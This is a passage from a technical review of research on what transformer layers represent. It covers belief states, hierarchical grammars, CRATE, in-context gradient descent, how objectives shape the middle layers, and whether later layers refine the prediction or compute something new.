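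Separate beliefs also appear when the processes influence each other. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on two processes that each take the other's output as input. Linear probes on the final layer recovered both beliefs almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the model's belief about one process with the belief from a different token sequence, the next-token prediction moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. The model was therefore using the representation, although the intervention didn't work for every process tested.

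Some processes have a more compact description if the hidden state can be a quantum state, so the right prediction of a layer's content may not be a list of probabilities. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that transformers trained on such processes fit the geometry of the compact description much better than that of beliefs from a classical approximation with limited memory.

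### Hidden variables learned in order

Linguists usually describe sentences as trees, with words grouped into phrases and phrases into clauses. One might expect early layers to recover the lowest level of the tree and later layers the higher ones. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) studied an artificial language in which a root symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on. After four levels there are 16 tokens, and the network has to predict the last one from the other 15. Every symbol has $m$ equally likely expansions, and no two symbols at the same level share one.

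The tree isn't visible, but it leaves statistical traces. Pairs of tokens that come from the same hidden symbol have the same correlations with the last token, so a learner can group them and treat each group as one variable. These correlations weaken with distance in the tree, so finding deeper variables takes more data. For a transformer, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that the number of training sequences has to be well above

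$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f}$$

to discover the structure up to depth $\ell$, where $v$ is the number of symbols at each level and $f$ is the share of possible symbol pairs that the grammar uses. With $v = 24$ and $m = 6$, $f$ is 0.25, and the thresholds for the first three depths are about 6,900, 249,000 and 9 million. The loss of trained transformers did fall in stages, and the way it approached its limit matched the theory.

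To check what the network had learned, the researchers changed the input by either replacing a hidden symbol with a random one or keeping the symbol and choosing another of its expansions. As training went on, the last layer became sensitive to replacing symbols deeper and deeper in the tree. After each stage, it mostly ignored a change of expansion, so it seemed to encode the hidden symbol rather than the particular tokens below it.

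But these measurements come from the last of the transformer's four layers. They show the order in which the model learns the variables during training, but they don't show that layer 1 computes the lowest level of the tree or layer 2 the next. Any attention layer can read all positions at once, so the architecture doesn't require the layers to follow the order of the tree's levels.

It does in the convolutional networks that Cagnetta and colleagues used for comparison. Each unit in the first layer receives two neighbouring tokens, each unit in the second receives four, and so on, so a unit can't represent a symbol that spans more tokens than it receives. These networks also apply the same weights at every position in a layer. In the example above, each additional level multiplies the data they need by 6, compared with 36 for transformers. The data and the loss were the same, so both the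 speed of learning and the link between tree level and layer depend on the architecture.

### CRATE: layers as compression steps

A belief state specifies what information a network should represent. Two other research programmes try to derive the operation that each layer performs. In one of them, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) starts from a measure of how good a representation is and designs a transformer, CRATE (Coding RATE Transformer), whose layers improve that measure.

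Put the $N$ token vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$, each with $d$ numbers. The coding rate estimates how much information it takes to store them with a precision of $\epsilon$:

$$R(Z) = \tfrac12\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}ZZ^\top\Big).$$

For two unit vectors in the plane, with $\epsilon = 1$, the rate is 0.69 if they are perpendicular and 0.55 if they are identical. Sparse rate reduction aims for a high rate for the tokens as a whole, a low rate within each of several learned subspaces $U_k$, and few non-zero coordinates. The quantity to maximise is

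$$R(Z)-\sum_k R(U_k^\top Z)-\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert Z\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries and $\lambda$ sets their cost. (The constant inside $R$ is adjusted to each subspace's dimension.)

According to the long version, each CRATE layer performs one step of an alternating procedure for optimising this objective. The first half of the layer lowers the rate within the subspaces. The gradient of this rate contains the inverse matrix $(I+cG_k)^{-1}$, where $G_k$ holds the dot products between all pairs of tokens after projection onto subspace $k$, and $c$ is a constant. The derivation approximates the inverse to first order as $I-cG_k$. Multiplying the tokens by $G_k$ gives sums of tokens weighted by their similarity, and applying a softmax to the similarities makes this very close to an attention head. The second half of the layer multiplies the tokens by a learned matrix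 and sets small values to zero, much like a feed-forward block.

The short version reports strong results on ImageNet-1K, a standard image-classification dataset, but does not claim to match the best transformers. Comparing the layers' actual behavior with the derivation is a more direct test of it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a later account of the theory, reports that the rate within subspaces and the measure of sparsity both fall consistently from layer to layer.

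The measured decrease in the objective is evidence that CRATE works roughly as intended, because its construction doesn't guarantee a decrease. Its layers are built from approximations that are sometimes poor and could make the objective worse. For a single number $u$, the approximation replaces $1/(1+u)$ with $1-u$. At $u = 0.1$ this gives 0.90 instead of 0.91, but at $u = 2$ it gives −1 instead of 0.33.

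CRATE is much weaker evidence about ordinary transformers. An ordinary attention head uses separate matrices for the query, key and value. The first two set the attention weights, and the third determines what the head moves. CRATE's derivation needs all three to be the same matrix. CRATE performs well despite this restriction, which suggests the additional freedom may not be essential, but doesn't show that networks with that freedom use the same method.

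CRATE also doesn't explain how the training loss determines a layer's content. Its designers build a second objective, sparse rate reduction, into the architecture. *Principles and Practice* explicitly separates this "optimization" in the forward pass from the "learning" in the backward pass. Training still has to find the subspaces $U_k$, which determine what the layer represents. So even if every layer compresses its input as described, we would know the form of its computation but not whether one of its subspaces relates to fur or to wheels.

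### Attention as gradient descent

The other programme concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, studied prompts made of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$, for which the model has to predict $y$. One way to do this is to fit a linear rule $y = Wx$ by gradient descent on the squared error over the examples. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the prediction for $x$ by

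$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-Wx_i)\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

An attention head without the softmax can compute exactly this sum. The dot product $x_i \cdot x$ is the attention score for example $i$, and the error $y_i - Wx_i$ is that example's value vector.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, $W$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.2. The first layer then adds $0.1 \times (2\times3 + 4\times6) = 3$ to the prediction. It also subtracts the updated prediction for each example from that example's target, leaving errors of 1 and 2. The second layer adds 1.5 and the third 0.75, so the prediction goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25 and approaches the correct answer, 6. If a network works this way, we know that layer $k$ contains the prediction and the errors after $k$ steps.

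Agreement between the outputs would be weak evidence, because other algorithms for linear regression also approach 6, so von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights. Different weights can implement the same construction, since only certain products of the weight matrices affect the result. After correcting for this, they found that the learned weights matched the construction. Minimizing the training loss produces the method here, whereas in CRATE it is built in by design. Training can also set the method's learning rate to the value that works best on average for the available number of steps.

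The exact equivalence holds for linear attention, but ordinary transformers use softmax attention. The construction also leaves the new input out of the positions that attention reads, which the paper treats as a minor deviation. The networks were trained on families of in-context regression tasks, not pretrained on text. The result is therefore a good example of an objective, a dataset and a simple architecture jointly determining a layer's computation, but it doesn't show what a language model does with examples in its prompt. The details may also depend on the setting. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) argues for a variant in which the network rescales the gradient before each step.

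### Tests on language models

Nobody can specify the hidden states behind ordinary text, so we can't calculate the correct belief about them after a given sentence and compare it with a layer's content. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addresses this by adding one known variable to otherwise natural text. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while an intervention pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Anyone with access to Gemma's probabilities can calculate the exact belief about which direction is active.

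A 110-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on these documents tracked the variable, though not closely. The best layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.49, and the probe identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. Much of this tracking may not require knowledge of the ring, since a second model, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. The two models were indistinguishable up to the first switch in each document, when knowing the ring can't help, so the difference of 0.08 probably reflects what the first model learned about the transitions.

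Researchers can also test full-sized language models on a known process by putting its output in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

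High values like these need careful controls, since a low-dimensional target is easy to fit from thousands of numbers. Probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed, as expected, but the beliefs were also surprisingly easy to read when the researchers used sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before, or on none. There is better evidence in two of the four families of processes, where the activations revealed more about the beliefs than the true next-letter probabilities do. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the models' states with a different one, and the predictions moved towards those that the new belief implies. This change could come entirely from the part of the belief that determines the next letter, and it is still unclear whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

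The theory didn't specify which layers would contain the beliefs. The best layer ranged from early to late, depending on the model and the process. In the example model, probes worked well in the early-to-middle layers and continued to work in the later ones, but interventions were most effective in the final third. Later layers often restored the original prediction after interventions in earlier ones. The models could also predict all 40 processes well, so these processes may not be typical.

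Even if someone identified the hidden states of ordinary text, there would be so many that a full belief over them could not fit in the residual stream, a problem Shai, Marzen and colleagues point out for both language and board games. In Othello the belief state is the board, and even there models represent the squares that matter for the next move better than the others. A language model would have to compress its beliefs much more severely. A theory that predicts the content of its layers would have to determine which distinctions the model discards, and that depends on how much each distinction reduces the loss, how easily the architecture can represent it, and how early the model learns it in training.

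## What happens to the middle layers when the objective is changed?

Training a transformer on a different objective can change its middle layers a lot, but most comparisons also change something else. Ideally, researchers would train the same network on the same text with two losses and compare the results layer by layer. Voita, Sennrich and Titov came fairly close to this in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019). They trained six-layer transformers on next-token prediction, a masked-token objective and translation, using the same sentences, layer design and initial weights. For translation, they examined the part of the network that reads the source sentence.

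### How much a state reveals about its token

At each layer, Voita and colleagues collected the states at 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated the mutual information between a state's cluster and the token at that position. A cluster containing only one kind of token would identify the token exactly, while a cluster split equally between "is" and "are" would leave one bit of uncertainty about the token.

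This information fell steadily with depth in the next-token model and more slowly in the translation model. In the masked-token model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. This fits what each loss requires, since a next-token model at "cabinet" has to output "are", while a masked-token model has to output the word at its own position.

Another test measured which states lie close together. In the next-token model, nearby states shared the same previous token progressively less often in higher layers. The grammar of the preceding words became more prominent in the lower layers, then faded as information about upcoming words replaced it.

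Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that even a decoder's final state at the last token almost surely identifies the whole prompt, so it would be too strong to say that the next-token model erases the past. Clusters and nearest neighbours pick up the largest differences between states but miss the small ones. This limitation also makes the recovery in the masked-token model ambiguous. Voita and colleagues think the top layers regain the token's identity from its context, but those layers could also be amplifying a faint trace of it. In either case, the objective seems to affect which information dominates the state.

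### The loss or the attention mask?

Models trained on different objectives differed much more than models trained on the same objective from different random starts. But the two models with the most similar states could attend in both directions, while the next-token model could attend only to the left.

A next-token model must not attend to later tokens, because it could then copy the next token from the input. A masked-token loss works with or without this restriction. A cleaner experiment would therefore restrict attention in both models and change only the loss, which this comparison didn't do.

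Corrupting the input can also have effects of its own. Rare tokens strongly influenced the states at other positions in the next-token and translation models, but not in the lower layers of the masked-token model. Voita and colleagues retrained the next-token and translation models with the same losses but with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, and the extreme influence disappeared. So this difference came from the corrupted input.

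The objectives also differ in which layers do most to reduce the loss during training. *A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions* (Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues, 2022) estimates each weight's contribution by multiplying its change at every training step by its gradient. For example, if a weight with a gradient of −2 grows by 0.01, it is counted as lowering the loss by 0.02. In the attention parts of 12-layer models, most of the reduction under the masked-token objective came from the last layers, some came from the first two, and little came from the middle. Under next-token prediction, layers 1 and 6 to 10 contributed more. The feed-forward parts contributed much more overall, and the last layer contributed the most under both objectives.

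These patterns held across different languages and amounts of text, so the data probably doesn't explain them, but the attention mask still could. A layer with a small share of the credit may still compute a lot. Its weights may settle early, after which the layer supplies information that later layers are still learning to use.

### Compression in the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the states of a prompt's tokens spread out at each layer. Put the states in the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $p_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$ divided by their sum. The matrix entropy is

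$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Four vectors of equal length at right angles to each other give four shares of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39, while four parallel vectors give an entropy of zero.

In Pythia-410M, a next-token transformer, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered, while in BERT it stayed generally high. Among image models, the entropy also fell and recovered in AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, but not in models trained on masked patches, labels or altered copies of an image. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training (predicting each element from the ones before it) drives the compression.

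The paper's results complicate this conclusion. Mamba, a language model without attention, also predicts the next token, but its entropy was much flatter across layers than Pythia's. BERT differs from Pythia in its attention mask, training text and placement of normalisation, as well as its loss.

Later work found a more immediate cause in the length of a single vector. Many decoders develop "massive activations", extremely large values in the state of the first token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a state must lower the matrix entropy. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others align with it. The largest share then satisfies

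$$p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

Suppose a prompt has 101 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The entropy is 4.6. If the first vector grows to length 1,000, the entropy drops to about 0.0015, although the other 100 vectors haven't changed.

Real models come close to this extreme. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the entropy fell at the layers where the first token's vector grew by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to that token in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy in the middle layers stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Some other models create this massive activation in several stages, and their compression disappeared completely only when every stage was removed.

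So a valley in this entropy is poor evidence that the middle layers compress the meaning of a text. To show that they do, one would have to leave the first token out of the measurement. The objective may still be an indirect cause, because the massive activations develop during training, by about step 1,000 in Pythia. But the architecture appears to matter too. Attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with no useful token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. Mamba has no attention heads of this kind, which may be why its curve is flatter. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the activations to the normalisation and weights of one layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied only decoders, so they didn't test whether a masked-token loss would prevent the massive activations.

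Skean and colleagues also compared layers on 32 tasks that use a text's vector for classification, clustering or ranking. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average advantage ranged from 2% to 16% across models. This was also true of BERT, so a deep entropy valley isn't necessary for good middle-layer representations. A plausible reason is that the last layers specialise in the output used to compute the loss. But intermediate layers don't have this advantage under every objective, since representations in the image models trained on masked patches kept improving up to the last layer.

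### Changing the objective partway through training

A model can also retain the effects of an objective it no longer trains on. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) further trained a 22-layer French masked-token model on biomedical text. One version switched to next-token prediction for 10 billion tokens, then returned to the masked-token objective for 1 billion. Another used the masked-token objective throughout.

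At the end, they divided the difference between the two versions' states by the difference between two masked-token runs with different random seeds. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7, but close to 1 in the middle and late layers. The middle layers changed a lot in every run, but two runs with the same objective already differed so much there that any effect of the detour was hard to detect.

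Freezing weights during the detour gave clearer evidence. The version with the detour averaged 61.6 on eight biomedical tasks, and the version without it averaged 58.9. Freezing layers 0 to 7 lowered the detour version's score to 59.3, while freezing layers 8 to 14 lowered it only to 61.2. The benefit therefore depended on changing the early layers' weights. Even with frozen weights, the middle layers could compute different states because they received different inputs.

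Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the effect to the denser signal of next-token prediction, which scores every token, while their masked-token training scores only 15% or 30% of them. The detour also prevented tokens from attending to later ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the attention mask.

Similar evidence comes from diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text and generate by refining a whole sequence over several steps. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, with Qwen2.5, a next-token model. In LLaDA's layers 1 to 13, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' states was above 0.95, but Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. LLaDA also kept 94% of its accuracy on grade-school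 maths problems with six of its 32 layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 kept 42% with four of its 28 skipped.

These two models differ in more than their objectives. Dream-7B is more revealing because it started from Qwen2.5's trained weights and was then trained as a diffusion model. Its pattern of similarity between layers remained close to Qwen2.5's, which Goel and colleagues interpret as a lasting effect of the initial weights. But Dream-7B also shares Qwen2.5's architecture, so isolating the effect of the weights would require a diffusion model with the same architecture trained from scratch. The result does show that we can't infer a model's layer structure from its latest objective alone.

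### A loss at every layer

Researchers can also apply the loss to the middle layers directly. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, did this with "aligned training", which puts the model's final classifier $W$ on every layer and averages the losses:

$$L_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}(Wh_\ell,\,y).$$

$N$ is the number of layers, $y$ is the correct answer and CE is minus the log of the probability assigned to $y$. Layer 6 now receives a gradient from its own prediction as well as from the layers above.

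This lets the model stop at an early layer on easy inputs and save computation. Earlier designs gave each layer a separate classifier, which would add about 80 million weights per layer to the largest GPT-2. Jiang and colleagues report that their models, which use one shared classifier, perform about as well. Compared with models trained the ordinary way, theirs had middle-layer states more similar to the final state, accuracy that rose steadily with depth, and a top answer that settled earlier.

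The final prediction may get worse, because its loss is only one term of the average. Suppose a change to a 12-layer model lowers the loss at each of the first 11 layers by 0.02 and raises it at the last by 0.10. The average falls by 0.01, so training favours the change. How often this conflict arises depends on the task and on how much spare capacity the network has.

A loss at every layer constrains the middle states more tightly but doesn't determine them. Jiang and colleagues' image model has vectors of 384 numbers and, on one dataset, ten possible answers. The differences between ten scores depend on at most nine directions in the vector, so the other 375 have no effect on that layer's own prediction. In a language model, the vocabulary is large enough for the score differences to depend on every direction. Roeder and colleagues' theorem would then apply at each layer, and two models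 with identical predictions at layer 6 would have layer-6 states that differ only by a linear map.

The additional loss also can't reward every useful intermediate step. In the parity example, knowing a xor b still leaves the answer equally likely to be 0 or 1. Computing a xor b therefore doesn't lower the loss on that layer's own prediction, even though the next layer needs the result.

### Predicting further ahead

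Another option is to keep the loss at the output but make the final state predict several tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives a version with a small function $f^{(k)}$ for each distance $k$ and a shared unembedding $U$, which amounts to minimising

$$L = -\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(Uf^{(k)}(h_t)\big)_{x_{t+k}},$$

where $h_t$ is the final state at position $t$ and $K$ is the furthest distance. The architecture and the attention mask can stay the same, so this is a cleaner change of objective than a switch to masked tokens. It also needn't affect how the finished model generates text. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) studies models that train on several tokens but still generate one at a time. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025),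 DeepSeek-V3 used a sequential form of multi-token training.

We can deduce part of the effect on the final state from a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. The histories "01" and "10" lead to the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the tokens after it. A next-token model can therefore give both histories the same final state, but a model that correctly predicts the next two tokens must give them different ones. With ordinary training, this distinction would depend on the pre-cached and shared signals, whereas two-token training provides a direct signal for it.

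Histories with similar futures may also move closer together. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that training on one history raises the model's confidence on another if both lead to the same later token, and reports that the representations of the two histories move towards each other. This could help a model form belief states, but it can also conflict with predicting the next token. For example, "The key to the cabinet" might continue with "is missing" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are missing". Training the model to predict "missing" pulls the two states together, but they have to differ for it to choose correctly between "is" and "are".

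The details of the loss matter too. If a text continues with "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, separate predictions for each position can be perfect without representing that "New" goes with "York" and "Los" with "Angeles". *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) trains on the joint probability of the sequence instead. Predicting a later token then requires the true tokens in between, which the method passes through a small additional module. The module is kept simple, which is meant to force the main hidden state to carry the information about later tokens.

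*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) adds "register" tokens that predict further ahead. Ordinary tokens can't attend to them, so the registers don't alter the ordinary states during a run. But both kinds of token use the same layers, and the registers need the earlier states to make their predictions, so the new loss can still change the middle layers through the shared and pre-cached parts of the gradient.

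A loss can also train the network to predict its own future states. A simple version would minimise $\lVert g(h_{\ell,t})-h_{\ell,t+1}\rVert^2$, where $g$ is a small predictor. This gives layer $\ell$ its own target, but training can change that target. If every state became the same constant vector, the loss would be zero and the states would carry no information. The objective needs another term, such as the next-token loss, to rule out this solution, and even then it does not fully determine which easily predicted features the network represents.

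### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Deployed language models usually go through further training after pretraining, often including reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers. In a simple form, the model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, receives a reward $r$, and changes its weights in the direction

$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $b$ is the average reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the average is 0.4, then a correct answer has a weight of 0.6 and a wrong one −0.4. The gradient of each token's log probability reaches the middle layers by the same routes as in pretraining. But the model now learns from its own text, and one score applies to all the tokens in an answer.

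*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning and supervised training on example answers changed the structure of the weights in nearly the same way. It conjectures that the better generalisation often credited to reinforcement learning comes from the variety of text it produces, which would make it an effect of the data more than of the loss. However, similar changes in weight structure don't guarantee similar behaviour.

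*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 64-layer code-writing model, trained with reinforcement learning to different trade-offs between correctness and efficiency. Their weights differed by nearly the same amount in each layer from 2 to 63. But when the researchers moved blocks of layers from one version to the other, layers 0 to 15 and 48 to 63 had almost no effect on the trade-off. The middle half, layers 16 to 47, accounted for the full shift, and layers 24 to 31 alone accounted for about half of it.

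Other tasks may depend on other layers. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mainly refined the middle-to-late layers of models that reason about images. Freezing the late layers during this training made the results substantially worse. The two studies divide the network differently and test different abilities, so they don't show where reinforcement learning has its effects in general.

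Measurements of the states themselves have similar limits. Skean and colleagues found higher matrix entropy in Qwen2.5-Math than in Qwen2.5 and suggested that training on written-out reasoning preserves more context. But Qwen2.5-Math had additional pretraining on mathematics, which could also explain the higher entropy. Nor can entropy show which content changed, whereas the Jacobian lens can compare base and post-trained models by the words their states make them likely to output.

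## Do the later layers compute anything new, or only refine the prediction?

In the most closely studied models, the later layers seem to work mainly on the prediction at the current position, and later positions make little use of the results. It's harder to say whether that work involves any new computation.

A model should continue the story "Ann has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister named Cara. Therefore, Cara is Ann's" with "daughter". A layer that combines "son" and "sister" into "daughter" computes something new. If the state a layer receives already gives "daughter" a probability of 0.6, and the layer raises this to 0.8 while making "niece" less likely, it refines the prediction. Late blocks tend to make small updates relative to the residual stream because the stream has grown so large, but a small update could either compute something new or refine the prediction.

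### Removing layers

Some doubts about the later layers come from attempts to make models smaller. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed up to half of a model's layers. According to Csordás, Manning and Potts in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), this hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but made the model worse at mathematics. They add that other studies of layer removal also found that mathematics suffered.

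A multiple-choice score can stay the same even when a model's predictions get much worse, because it depends only on which answer is most probable. Suppose that removing layers lowers the probability of the correct letter from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises the other three letters to 0.2 each. The model still gets the question right, but its loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.92.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining them. The models typically kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was catastrophic in some. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, and swapping did less harm than deleting.

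Lad and colleagues think the residual stream explains much of this robustness. Several components can contribute to the same prediction by different routes, so the network can still work without one. Later layers also sometimes correct the errors that a deletion causes. If so, a model may do well without a layer that is normally useful.

### The case for refinement

Csordás and colleagues asked what each layer contributes while the network is intact, and which later computations depend on it. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They defined the contribution of layer $\ell$ as everything it adds to the stream, $c_\ell = h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$, and measured its size relative to the stream, $\lVert c_\ell\rVert/\lVert h_\ell\rVert$. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near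 the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Those layers also appear as a separate regime under the Jacobian lens.

The direction of the contributions changed at about the same depth. In the first half, most had a negative cosine similarity with the stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. In the second half, the similarity was positive, which they interpret as strengthening existing features. They acknowledge that this interpretation can miss new features. If the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (1, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.71, so the layer appears to strengthen an existing feature, although it also writes to a direction that was empty.

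Their main evidence comes from skipping layers. They ran a problem normally, ran it again without layer $s$, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\lVert c_\ell-\bar c_\ell\rVert}{\lVert c_\ell\rVert},$$

where $\bar c_\ell$ is the contribution of layer $\ell$ in the second run. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) and adds (3, 3) after the skip, the change is 0.2. Skipping a layer in the first half disrupted many later layers. Skipping one in the second half disrupted them much less, but it still had a large effect on the output probabilities.

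In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effects only after it, to separate effects on later positions from those on the current one. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens showed that the intermediate predictions start to approach the final one at roughly the depth where the layers' contributions drop. The researchers conclude that the second half refines the current prediction and computes few results that the model reuses.

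### How far the skipping results go

The architecture explains part of this pattern, since the influence on later positions has to fall to zero by the last attention layer. But the architecture doesn't require that influence to collapse halfway up, with half of the attention layers remaining, so the early drop reflects something the model learned.

The small contributions help explain the weak effects on later layers. If a layer adds a vector 2% as long as the stream, skipping it changes the next layer's input by about 2%, and most layers' outputs will change only slightly. This makes the large effect on the current prediction more surprising. These small updates must point in directions that matter for the output, as one would expect from the high curvature that Mudarisov and colleagues measured in late layers.

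The number of problems is a more serious limit. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum effect over all positions and problems so that rarely used computations would still show up. But if only one problem in a hundred requires some late computation, a random sample of ten will include no such problem about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10}\approx0.90$).

They found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and somewhat weaker ones in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous positions, and the model started combining information from those positions only around layer 40. Its late layers still had little effect on later predictions, but they did the combining that the first half of the layers does in Llama.

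### A stretched-out copy?

If additional layers allowed new kinds of computation, a deep model's states should contain things that a shallower model's states lack. Csordás and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, which have 28 and 48 layers. They trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one and measured the error relative to the length of the large model's state. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues infer that the large model performs the same kind of computation as the small one, in smaller steps.

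That fits the result, but so does a large model that does everything the small one does and also computes something new. For example, a new feature could account for 1% of the squared length of the large model's state. A map that reproduced everything else would have a relative error of only 0.1, and the best match could still be at the same relative depth. The experiment also used just one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

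The additional layers do seem useful. Across 132 open base models, depth predicted benchmark performance even after Csordás and colleagues accounted for the widths of the residual stream and the feed-forward parts. Smaller steps might explain the gain, or the skipping experiments might not detect what the extra layers do.

### Where does refinement begin?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put a number on the transition. They call the depth at which refinement takes over the "effective depth", and locate it in three ways. The first is the layer where the cosine similarity between contributions and stream turns positive. The other two use the logit lens: the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the five top tokens start to overlap with the final five by more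 than 0.3. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, they report these depths as fractions of the network:

| Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity turns positive | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence below half its maximum | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Top-five overlap above 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

HellaSwag tests everyday understanding of text, and AIME24 is a high-school maths competition. In each row, the depth is much the same for all three tasks, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use more of its layers for harder problems. But refinement occupies more than a quarter of the network by the cosine measure and about a twentieth by the overlap measure, so it's difficult to say what share of the layers is "ineffective".

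Hu and colleagues also report that the fraction stays roughly constant as models grow. By the cosine measure on HellaSwag, it is 0.61 in the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, 0.58 at 14 billion and 0.69 at 32 billion, with no sign that larger models stop earlier. They acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are unstable. By the KL measure, one small model trained on long written-out reasoning had an effective depth of layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

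Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning showed no consistent increase in effective depth over the models they started from. Each token they write takes another full pass through the network, so they can solve harder problems without computing more in any single pass.

### Four stages

Lad and colleagues propose that layers fall into four stages by depth, each doing a different kind of work. They tested this on five families of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

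In the first stage, which they call "detokenization", early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers concentrates on the nearest tokens, and the researchers found an early head in Pythia 2.8B that gathers the pieces of words split over several tokens. In the second stage, "feature engineering", the model builds up meanings. Linear probes on the middle layers were the most accurate at telling whether "bank" meant a riverside or a business, though the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions there.

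The third stage, "prediction ensembling", turns these features into candidates for the next token. The evidence comes from individual feed-forward neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows how the neuron shifts each vocabulary token's logit. A "prediction neuron" strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and has little effect on most others. These neurons start to appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. As they become more common, the logit lens gets closer to the final output. Lad and colleagues also trained probes to predict from selected neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Combining several prediction neurons worked better than using any one of them, consistent with ensembling.

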